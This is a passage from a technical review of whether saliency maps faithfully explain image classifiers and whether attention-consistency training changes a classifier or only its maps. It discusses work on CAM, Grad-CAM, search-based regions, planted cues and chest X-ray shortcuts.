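Δ(T(I), T(S)) = f(T(I)) − f(T(I∖S)) = f(I) − f(I∖S) = Δ(I, S).

If a classifier is invariant to flipping, each region of the flipped image matters exactly as much as its counterpart in the original, and a faithful map has to show this. Crabbé and van der Schaar base their robustness scores on the same principle, that any faithful explanation of an invariant model must reflect the invariance.

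Trained classifiers are rarely exactly invariant, so it matters how wrong the argument's conclusion can be when its first premise is only nearly true. For gradients the argument can fail completely, as an earlier section explained. For removal the error is bounded. If the scores of an image and its mirror image never differ by more than ε, with or without a region covered, then the drops caused by covering that region never differ by more than 2ε, because each drop is a difference of two scores. With ε = 0.1, a region whose removal lowers the original's score by 3 points must lower the mirror image's score by between 2.8 and 3.2. The bound is useless for single pixels, whose removal may change the score by much less than 0.1, but it is informative for regions as large as a leg or a wheel.

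Crabbé and van der Schaar say more generally that a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model should keep a high, though not perfect, equivariance score. This holds for explanations that remove large regions of the image, but a gradient map may be accurate without scoring high, because the model's gradients can differ between the original image and the transformed one.

By the same argument, if a map is inconsistent, the classifier is imperfectly invariant, the map is unfaithful, or both. The maps alone are not enough to tell which. Pillai and Pirsiavash named the same two possible causes, although by inconsistency they meant that a map conflicts with what people know about the image, not that it fails to follow a transform.

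One way to study mismatches between maps is to hold either the classifier or the explanation method fixed. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly tested classifiers that were invariant by design, so they could attribute the mismatches to the explanation methods. Pillai and Pirsiavash instead took the explanation method as given and trained the network, leaving better methods to other researchers. If the method is unfaithful, this training may correct faults the network does not have.

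Inconsistency is harder to diagnose with CAM, because its maps can disagree even though each is exact on the grid. Unless its architecture prevents it, an invariant network could collect the evidence from the same leg in one cell for the original image and in an unrelated cell for the mirror image. Both maps would account for the score exactly, and the error would come from enlarging them, which treats a cell's position as the position of the evidence.

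### Consistent but unfaithful

A map can be consistent without being faithful. The network in the HiResCAM example is exactly invariant under left-right flips because its weights are symmetrical. Its Grad-CAM map flips exactly with the image, but it peaks in the wrong place for both the original and the flipped image.

Something similar seems to happen with real maps. Tětková and Hansen tested eight methods under six transforms, and Guided Backprop was the most stable on average. But it and the related deconvolution method scored low on pixel flipping compared with the others. The paper explains the low scores by citing earlier theoretical work, which found that both methods partly reconstruct the input image and depend little on the model. A reconstruction of the image moves with the image. All three variants of relevance propagation, however, were fairly stable and also did well on pixel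 flipping, so the two qualities are compatible.

The evidence against Guided Backprop is weaker than this comparison suggests. The method looks unfaithful when single pixels are blackened, but quite faithful in Binder and colleagues' test, which blurs patches instead. There it did substantially better than plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Relevance propagation did well in both tests.

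The second test may overrate Guided Backprop. The method tends to trace edges, and blurring changes a picture most at edges, so the map could find the most damaging patches without revealing much about the network. But the first test is also biased, since scattered black dots create new edges everywhere. Guided Backprop also passed the modified randomisation test with two objects, so its maps depend at least partly on the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, takes the stricter view that methods which fail the original randomisation test cannot help users understand a model, however well they do on other measures.

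Crabbé and van der Schaar describe their equivariance scores as one of several criteria researchers should use to judge explanations. They do not claim that a high score makes an explanation faithful.

### An edge detector

An edge detector can produce a consistent map that explains nothing about a classifier, because it doesn't use one. It marks abrupt changes in brightness. If it records only the strength of each change and not its direction, its output follows flips and quarter turns exactly. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detector output with maps from common attribution methods and found them strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backprop. Edge maps also look plausible, since the edges of a bird fall on the bird, and the researchers warn that a viewer who already knows the label may read an explanation into them.

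Their analysis of a simple network suggests why real attribution maps can resemble edge maps. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive response. In a uniform area, all pixels have the same pattern of positive responses and so the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern changes, so the edge stands out in the map. This happens with random filter values as well as learned ones.

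Testing consistency under flips cannot distinguish an edge detector from a faithful explanation, but randomising the classifier's weights or changing the label from "bird" to "aeroplane" can, because neither change affects the edge detector's output.

### A boat recognised by its water

Draelos and Carin describe a model that identifies boats by the water around them. A faithful map of this model can flip whenever the image does and still highlight the water instead of the boat. Like a faithful map of the fish classifier that relies on a hand, it is then consistent and faithful but not plausible.

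For this reason Draelos and Carin insist that nobody should use overlap with the object to judge whether an explanation is correct. They would use it only when a map is already known to be faithful, in which case low overlap reveals something about the model. HiResCAM maps for their own networks overlapped with the objects by only about 29 per cent, and they conclude that the networks seem to make some use of the background. That may be right, but the low overlap doesn't establish it, because a network that used only a bird's head would also have a low overlap.

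They also hold that the only way to know a method is faithful is to prove it. For pixels there is usually no such proof, since theirs applies only to the grid. Covering the water and measuring how the score changes gives imperfect evidence of faithfulness, but it does test whether the classifier uses the water.

### A sign that points left

Some transforms change the correct label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and the mirror image of a "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign. Tětková and Hansen rightly exclude such cases, because the first premise of the argument should be false for them.

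A good classifier of road signs cannot have CAM maps that are consistent under flipping. Suppose it gives the label "turn left" a score of 4 for a sign and −4 for the sign's mirror image. Without a bias term, the two maps must average 4 and −4, and flipping a map doesn't change its average, so they cannot match. The flip loss of Guo and colleagues would be at least 64 for this image and label, and training on it would push the classifier towards ignoring the arrow's direction. A classifier that ignored the direction could have perfectly consistent maps, but it couldn't tell left-turn signs from right-turn signs.

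Whether a transform preserves the label depends on the set of labels as well as the picture. For example, flipping a photograph of a road sign preserves the label if the label is just "road sign".

### Different evidence in the mirror image

In the last case, the transform preserves the label and the score stays the same, but the classifier uses different parts of the picture. Suppose a classifier recognises a brand of jeans partly by a logo at the waist, but cannot recognise the logo when it is mirrored. In the mirror image it relies instead on the fold of the fabric along the legs, which its filters detect only in the mirrored orientation. The score happens to be 3 for both images.

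If a classifier relies on the logo in the original image but on the legs in the mirror image, a faithful map will mark different features in each and fail the consistency test. A map that marked the logo in both would pass the test but be wrong about the mirror image.

This does not contradict the argument from invariance, which requires equal scores for covered images too. Covering parts of the two pictures shows that the classifier is not invariant after all:

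| | Score, original | Score, mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 3 | 3 |
| Logo covered | 1 | 3 |
| Legs covered | 3 | 1 |

When a map fails to follow a transform, the same procedure can help show whether the classifier's evidence changed or the map is wrong. One covers the region marked by the first map in both pictures, then does the same for the region marked by the second map. Covering part of a picture makes it unnatural, but equally so in a picture and its mirror image, so this is less of a problem for the comparison than for a single drop in score. If the drops differ between the two pictures, as in the table, the classifier uses different evidence in each. If covering the logo had lowered both scores by 2 and covering the legs had lowered neither, the classifier would have relied on the logo both times, and the map that moved to the legs would be wrong.

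## Whether the training changes the classifier or only its map

Suppose a classifier's attention maps did not flip with the image before consistency training, but do afterwards. The classifier may have learned to use the same leg or wheel in an image and its flipped copy. Or it may classify images just as it did before, and only its maps have changed.

Supporters of the first reading can argue that the training must change the classifier because a CAM map has no parameters of its own. The map is computed from the same feature maps and label weights as the label's score, so a network can lower the loss only by changing the parts that produce its predictions. Guo and colleagues' accuracy gains over plain augmentation confirm that the predictions change. If the map correctly shows the evidence the classifier uses, a different map also means different evidence. Pillai and colleagues state this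 premise explicitly for their contrastive method: "Assuming Grad-CAM is a truthful interpretation method". They chose Grad-CAM because it had passed the randomisation test and is differentiable, so it can be used in a training loss.

Critics argue that training may correct the map without changing the basis of the decision, because a network has millions of weights and a map may have only 49 cells. The network would then look consistent only under the explanation method used in training. Pillai and colleagues concede part of this. They describe their result as a model tuned to be explainable for a given method, and they warn in their ethics statement that Grad-CAM can show the same evidence for a wrong prediction as for a right one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, cite earlier work in which retraining changed a model's maps but had little effect on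 its behaviour.

### Equal predictions, different maps

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different CAM maps. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, trace one cause to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities in classifiers that choose a single label:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' scores. If we add the same number Δ_k to every label's weight for channel k, all the scores change by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. But every label's CAM map gains the extra term Σ_k Δ_k · F_k(m,n).

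For example, suppose a classifier has the labels "boat" and "car" and two feature maps, one for water and one for hulls. Each map averages 1 if its feature is visible and 0 otherwise. In network A, the "boat" weights are 2 for water and 0 for hulls, and both "car" weights are 0. In network B, the water weights are 2 lower and the hull weights 2 higher, so the "boat" weights are 0 for water and 2 for hulls, and the "car" weights are −2 for water and 2 for hulls.

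| Visible | Boat and car scores, A | Boat and car scores, B | Probability of "boat", both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and hull | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 88% |
| Water only | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 88% |
| Hull only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 50% |

The choice between "boat" and "car" depends only on the water in both networks, but the "boat" map marks only the water in network A and only the hull in network B. Network B's map is correct for the boat score, since the hull does raise it. But the hull raises the car score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting the "car" map from the "boat" map removes what the two scores share and leaves the water in both networks.

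Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent last layers of this kind for a real network. They combined several pictures into one image and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the picture matching the label being explained. With relevance propagation, that share was 65.7 per cent for one layer and 11.9 per cent for the other.

They also froze a ResNet-50's features and trained only the last layer, using either the usual softmax loss or one that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. With features from one pretraining method, DINO, the yes-or-no loss raised the share from 52 to 92 per cent. The two trained layers were not exactly equivalent, but they used identical features, so the 40-point gain required no change in what the network detects.

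This doesn't show that consistency training uses the same freedom. Grad-CAM maps on ordinary networks did not improve consistently in these experiments. The freedom to shift all the scores equally without changing the predictions also exists only with softmax, which the contrastive method's ImageNet classifiers use. Guo and colleagues gave every label its own sigmoid, so such a shift would have changed their predictions.

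### A map loss that changed predictions

A loss on maps can alter what a classifier decides. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) studied distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. They added a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 student and a ResNet-34 teacher on ImageNet. Agreement is the share of test images that both networks label the same way.

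| Training pictures | Accuracy without and with map loss | Agreement without and with map loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per class | 49.8 → 54.9 | 55.5 → 61.7 |
| 200 per class | 63.1 → 64.1 | 71.9 → 73.2 |
| All | 71.8 → 71.8 | 81.2 → 81.6 |

The team also trained students on bird pictures in which the background almost determined the label, using a teacher that had learned to focus on the bird. When they reversed the backgrounds at test time, students trained with the map loss did significantly better than those trained without it. This is hard to explain if the loss affected only the maps. In another experiment, a vision transformer learned from a convolutional teacher's maps, and its own maps then largely shifted with the image.

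However, a teacher's map gives the student information it lacks. An attention-consistency loss compares a network's map only with another map from the same network, so it has no outside source to correct a mistake that both maps share. The distillation results show that training on maps can change the evidence a classifier uses, but they do not show that training for consistency has this effect.

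### Checking with a second explanation method

If consistency training makes a classifier rely more on the object, an explanation method not used in the training should detect the change. Pillai and colleagues tested this with cMWP, a form of excitation backpropagation that sends a signal from the label back through the network's positive weights and subtracts the corresponding signal against the label. The table gives Content Heatmap scores for ResNet50 on ImageNet.

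| Training | Grad-CAM | cMWP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.77 | 74.78 |
| Composite images | 59.42 | 75.08 |
| Contrastive | 71.75 | 75.50 |

Contrastive training raised the Grad-CAM score by 17 points and the cMWP score by 0.7. Pillai and colleagues conclude that the improvement generalises to another explanation method, but so small a rise in the cMWP score is weak support for that.

Part of the difference arises because cMWP started at 74.78 and had less room to improve than Grad-CAM, which started at 54.77. But the contrastive method closed 38 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with Grad-CAM and only 3 per cent with cMWP. The practical ceiling may be well below 100, since coarse maps spill over the edges of an object, but it would be a coincidence if it were just above 75.

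The results before contrastive training suggest another interpretation. According to the cMWP maps, three quarters of the ordinary network's evidence already came from inside the object's box, a larger share than Grad-CAM showed even after the training. If the cMWP maps are accurate, the training mostly corrected a fault in the Grad-CAM maps, since little of the network's evidence was misplaced to begin with. If the Grad-CAM maps are accurate instead, the network changed a lot in a way that cMWP didn't detect. The Content Heatmap score can't show which maps are accurate, and it would also miss a shift within the object, such as from a woodpecker's body to its head.

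The contrastive method also raised the insertion score of the Grad-CAM maps from 0.486 to 0.522. Unlike the Content Heatmap score, the insertion score depends on the classifier's output. But training changed the network as well as the map, so the score could have risen because the network got better at recognising incomplete pictures, even if the map ranked their parts no better. Restoring the pixels in random order for both networks would show how much of the gain came from the network, but Pillai and colleagues report neither this control nor a deletion score.

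*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* reports the missing deletion score when testing the contrastive method on brain scans. It also uses IROF, which divides the picture into regions and removes them in order of their average value in the map.

| Measure | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Map's peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
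| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. A network that had only become more confident about incomplete pictures would produce the same insertion and deletion results, because its probability would be higher at every stage of both tests. The differences are also small, each about as large as the standard deviation across the five groups of patients, and the study used a single random seed. Earlier work had also shown that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in these scans from parts of the picture outside the tumour. Better-placed maps therefore don't establish that the network had started to rely on the tumour.

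### Training on a search instead of a heatmap

Jiao and colleagues accept the critics' argument and conclude that the loss should use a more faithful explanation. They replace Grad-CAM with LIMA, a search that covers parts of the picture and observes how the classifier responds. For each training picture it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into 16 regions and start from a black image.
2. Try revealing each candidate region, and keep the one that gives the highest value of a score Ψ.
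3. Repeat until the visible regions alone give the predicted label a probability of 0.7.

The score adds three parts. One is the label's probability when only the selected regions S are visible, and another is the drop from 1 in its probability when they alone are hidden. The third, c(S), rewards a confident prediction. Writing p for the label's probability, we have

Ψ(S) = p(S) + [1 − p(I∖S)] + c(S).

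The search yields an ordered list, such as head, then front legs, then tail. Jiao and colleagues then flip the picture and train the network to make the mirrored regions win in the same order. At step i, let q_i(r) be the score Ψ after adding region r to the mirrored regions already chosen, and let r_i* be the region that ought to win. The ranking loss is the average, over all steps and all rival regions r, of

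max(0, q_i(r) − q_i(r_i*) + δ),

where δ is a small safety margin. The stopping loss applies to the complete mirrored list S̃:

max(0, 0.7 − p(S̃) + δ).

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the head should score highest at the first step. It scores 1.5, while three rivals score 1.6, 1.45 and 1.0. Their penalties are 0.2, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.083. If the full list gives the label a probability of only 0.6, the stopping loss adds 0.2.

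The search involves discrete choices, which have no gradient. But once it has fixed the list, both losses depend only on the network's outputs for partly covered pictures, so ordinary training can lower them. The method skips pictures that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and those whose selected regions cover too much of the frame, since their lists would make poor targets. It applies the losses only once every 20 training steps. An epoch on ImageNet takes 5.4 hours, the same as with the contrastive method, but needs 39 gigabytes of memory instead of 64.

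This design addresses part of the critics' objection. The network can't satisfy the losses by rearranging an internal grid, because it has to respond differently to covered pictures. But it could learn to recognise a dog from its head alone, and the grass could still influence its decision when the whole picture is visible.

### What the search-based training achieved

Jiao and colleagues compared their method with the composite-image and contrastive methods on two vision transformers, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured stability by how much the regions found before and after a flip overlap.

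| Network and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16, composite images | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B/16, contrastive | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B/16, search-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16, baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L/16, composite images | 89.78% | 0.15 | 0.391 | 0.086 |
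| ViT-L/16, contrastive | 90.08% | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
| ViT-L/16, search-based | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

The search-based method did best on all three measures of the regions and lost little accuracy. Training on one kind of map did not change the stability of maps from the two earlier methods, which seems to support the critics.

That comparison is less fair than it looks. Both earlier methods used Grad-CAM on ResNets, but Jiao and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with the gradient method Grad-ECLIP. On ResNet50, the contrastive method had greatly increased the share of the map that fell on the object, even on new pictures. On ViT-B/16, that share fell from 74.0 to 64.0 per cent when measured with Grad-ECLIP, which was also the method used in the training. The adapted version failed by its own standard, so its failure to influence the search is weak evidence about the original.

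Accuracy on transformed images is better evidence that training changed the classifier, because it doesn't depend on any map. Jiao and colleagues report this accuracy for two convolutional networks on the full ImageNet. Each entry gives the baseline's accuracy, then the search-based method's.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.34 → 80.22 | 83.75 → 83.45 |
| Off-centre crops | 72.58 → 72.61 | 78.07 → 77.94 |
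| Rotated 15 to 45 degrees | 67.65 → 68.34 | 75.38 → 75.22 |
| Distorted perspective | 77.82 → 78.45 | 80.04 → 80.83 |
| Shrunk | 75.82 → 76.67 | 78.89 → 79.71 |

The average gain on transformed images is 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, which became slightly worse on crops and rotations. These effects are small for a method meant to make recognition robust to such changes. The paper also claims that ViT-B/16 improved on every transform, but it gives no figures, and the same passage contains drafting notes about numbers still to be supplied.

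The effect was larger on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. ViT-B/16 scored 36.6 per cent after plain fine-tuning, 38.8 with composite images, 39.1 with the contrastive method and 40.9 with the search-based one. The two earlier methods therefore seem to have changed the classifier, even though their stability scores stayed the same. The search-based method's lead over them is harder to interpret, because it used a quarter of their learning rate, and gentler fine-tuning may preserve more of what the network learned in pretraining.

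### Smaller regions and higher scores

Jiao and colleagues computed stability, insertion and deletion with the same search that their loss trains on. The stopping loss trains the network to recognise a picture from a few regions, which is close to what insertion measures. The score Ψ rewards regions whose removal hurts the prediction, which is close to what deletion measures. Good results on both show that the training reached its goal and that the network now responds differently to covered pictures, but they aren't independent evidence that the explanations became more faithful. A very low deletion score may even be unwelcome in practice, because the classifier then fails soon after something hides the most important regions.

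Stability is also a problematic measure because the regions shrank during training, and the score tends to be higher for smaller regions, since it penalises pairs that together cover more than two thirds of the picture. If the search placed its regions at random and each covered a share a of the picture, the expected overlap would be about a² and the combined area about 2a − a², giving a ratio of a/(2 − a). For a = 0.55, the baseline's average, the ratio is 0.38. The combined area is then 80 per cent of the picture, and the penalty reduces the score to 0.08.

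The size of the regions after training is uncertain because the paper gives three different averages for what appears to be the same ViT-B/16, each with a pointing score of 0.8906.

| Average region | Stability if placed at random | Stability reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55.0% (baseline) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 24.5% (search-based) | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 31.0% (search-based) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 37.0% (search-based) | 0.23 | 0.27 |

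Shrinking the regions would thus raise the score by 0.06 to 0.15, even if they followed a flip no better than before. The reported gain is 0.13. This estimate is rough because it treats every picture as having a region of average size, but it shows that smaller regions could account for much of the doubling in stability.

Jiao and colleagues also trained a version that used only the confidence part of Ψ. Its regions covered 55.0 per cent of the picture, the same as the baseline's, yet its stability was better, at 0.25. Unless the region sizes had become much more uneven, something other than shrinkage improved the match. A fairer measure would compare regions of equal size, for example the four highest-ranked of the 16 in each picture.

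Results from Grad-ECLIP, an explanation method that the search-based training did not use, are mixed. On ViT-L/16, the share of the map on the object rose from 44.8 to 50.5 per cent, and the pointing score rose from 0.491 to 0.559. On ViT-B/16, the share rose only from 74.0 to 75.0 per cent, and the pointing score fell slightly.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check of this kind in *Where Not to Learn*. Their team, which overlaps with that of Jiao and colleagues, used the same search but trained the network to prefer regions inside an annotated object instead of regions that follow a flip. They evaluated three networks with two explanation methods that the training had not used, and the maps improved in five of the six cases. For ResNet-101, the share of pictures in which Grad-CAM pointed to the object rose from 37.9 to 48.9 per cent. With RISE, which covers random parts of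 the picture and averages the responses, it rose from 40.3 to 46.0 per cent.

Transfer to other explanation methods is therefore possible. But the ordinary ResNet-101 was a weak baseline, with 41.2 per cent accuracy against 55.9 for the new method. Two controls trained without an explanation loss, using the same object outlines only to remove or replace backgrounds, reached 56.3 and 55.9 per cent. On another dataset, the search-based training beat both controls by at least 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues caution that agreement between maps doesn't prove that the network relies on the marked region.

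### Planted cues

A more direct test is to plant a misleading cue of known strength in the training pictures and measure how much the trained network relies on it. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the top left corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matched the garment's label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training pictures. They then tested the trained networks on pictures with random cues, on garments without a cue, and on cues without a garment. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied heavily on the strong cues.

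The researchers then tried four extra losses that all use the garment's outline. Two act on a gradient map. One penalises any weight outside the garment, and the other rewards similarity to the outline. The remaining two use altered pictures to train the network to classify the garment on a blank background and to be unsure when the garment is hidden.

The losses on the map raised the share of the map inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6. Training on garments without their background raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and reduced reliance on the square and on strong background cues, while improving the maps only modestly. It helped less with the tint, which covers the garment too. (These figures are for a ResNet18; a vision transformer gave similar results with smaller gains.)

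The improvement in the maps also depended on the method used to produce them. It appeared with two other gradient methods, but was weaker and less regular with methods that cover parts of the picture. The critics would predict this pattern, in which a loss on one kind of map mostly improves that kind and closely related ones.

In one case, training changed the map more than the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four losses to train a network on garment images with a square that matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The network came to rely more on the garment and less on the square, and its maps moved to the garment. Yet the maps were less faithful than an ordinary network's when the researchers tested them by removing pixels in order of importance. They attribute this to the network still responding somewhat to the square, which the maps had nearly stopped showing. The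 ordinary network's maps were more faithful because they marked the square it was using.

None of these losses compares a picture with a transformed copy, and the maps are pixel gradients rather than CAM maps, so the experiment tests attention consistency only by analogy. If anything, the analogy probably favours consistency training, because the outline marks which part of the picture matters, which a flip doesn't do.

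### Better maps without better predictions, and the reverse

In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found the same separation on real X-rays. They had initially expected networks with well-placed maps to do better on new data. In one task, 90 per cent of the training scans with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from another. In a second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The test scans reversed both patterns, so a network that had learned them would do badly.

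They compared ordinary training with five methods that use the outline of the relevant area, three of which are in the table below. One shuffles all the pixels outside the outline during training. Another, ActDiff, shows the network both the full scan and the shuffled one and penalises differences between their internal features. The third, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the outline. AUC is the probability that a diseased scan scores higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap compares the gradient map with the outline.

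| Training | Hospital cue, AUC | Hospital cue, overlap | Direction cue, AUC | Direction cue, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

With the hospital cue, shuffling the background gave the best predictions without improving the maps, while ActDiff and GradMask improved both. With the direction cue, GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best predictions and slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Across all the networks trained on X-rays with a cue, well-placed maps showed no positive correlation with good predictions. They did only on simple artificial pictures, where the cue was a box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that real cues may not always be in a separate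 part of the picture. A difference in contrast between two hospitals, for instance, appears both inside and outside the lungs, so a map can't show whether a network is using the lung's shape or its contrast.

ActDiff is the closest of these methods to two-branch training, since it also runs two versions of a picture through one network and penalises a mismatch. But it compares features instead of maps, and its transform destroys the background, so a network that relied on the background has to change to avoid the penalty. A flip loss doesn't force this change, because flipping a picture keeps its background.
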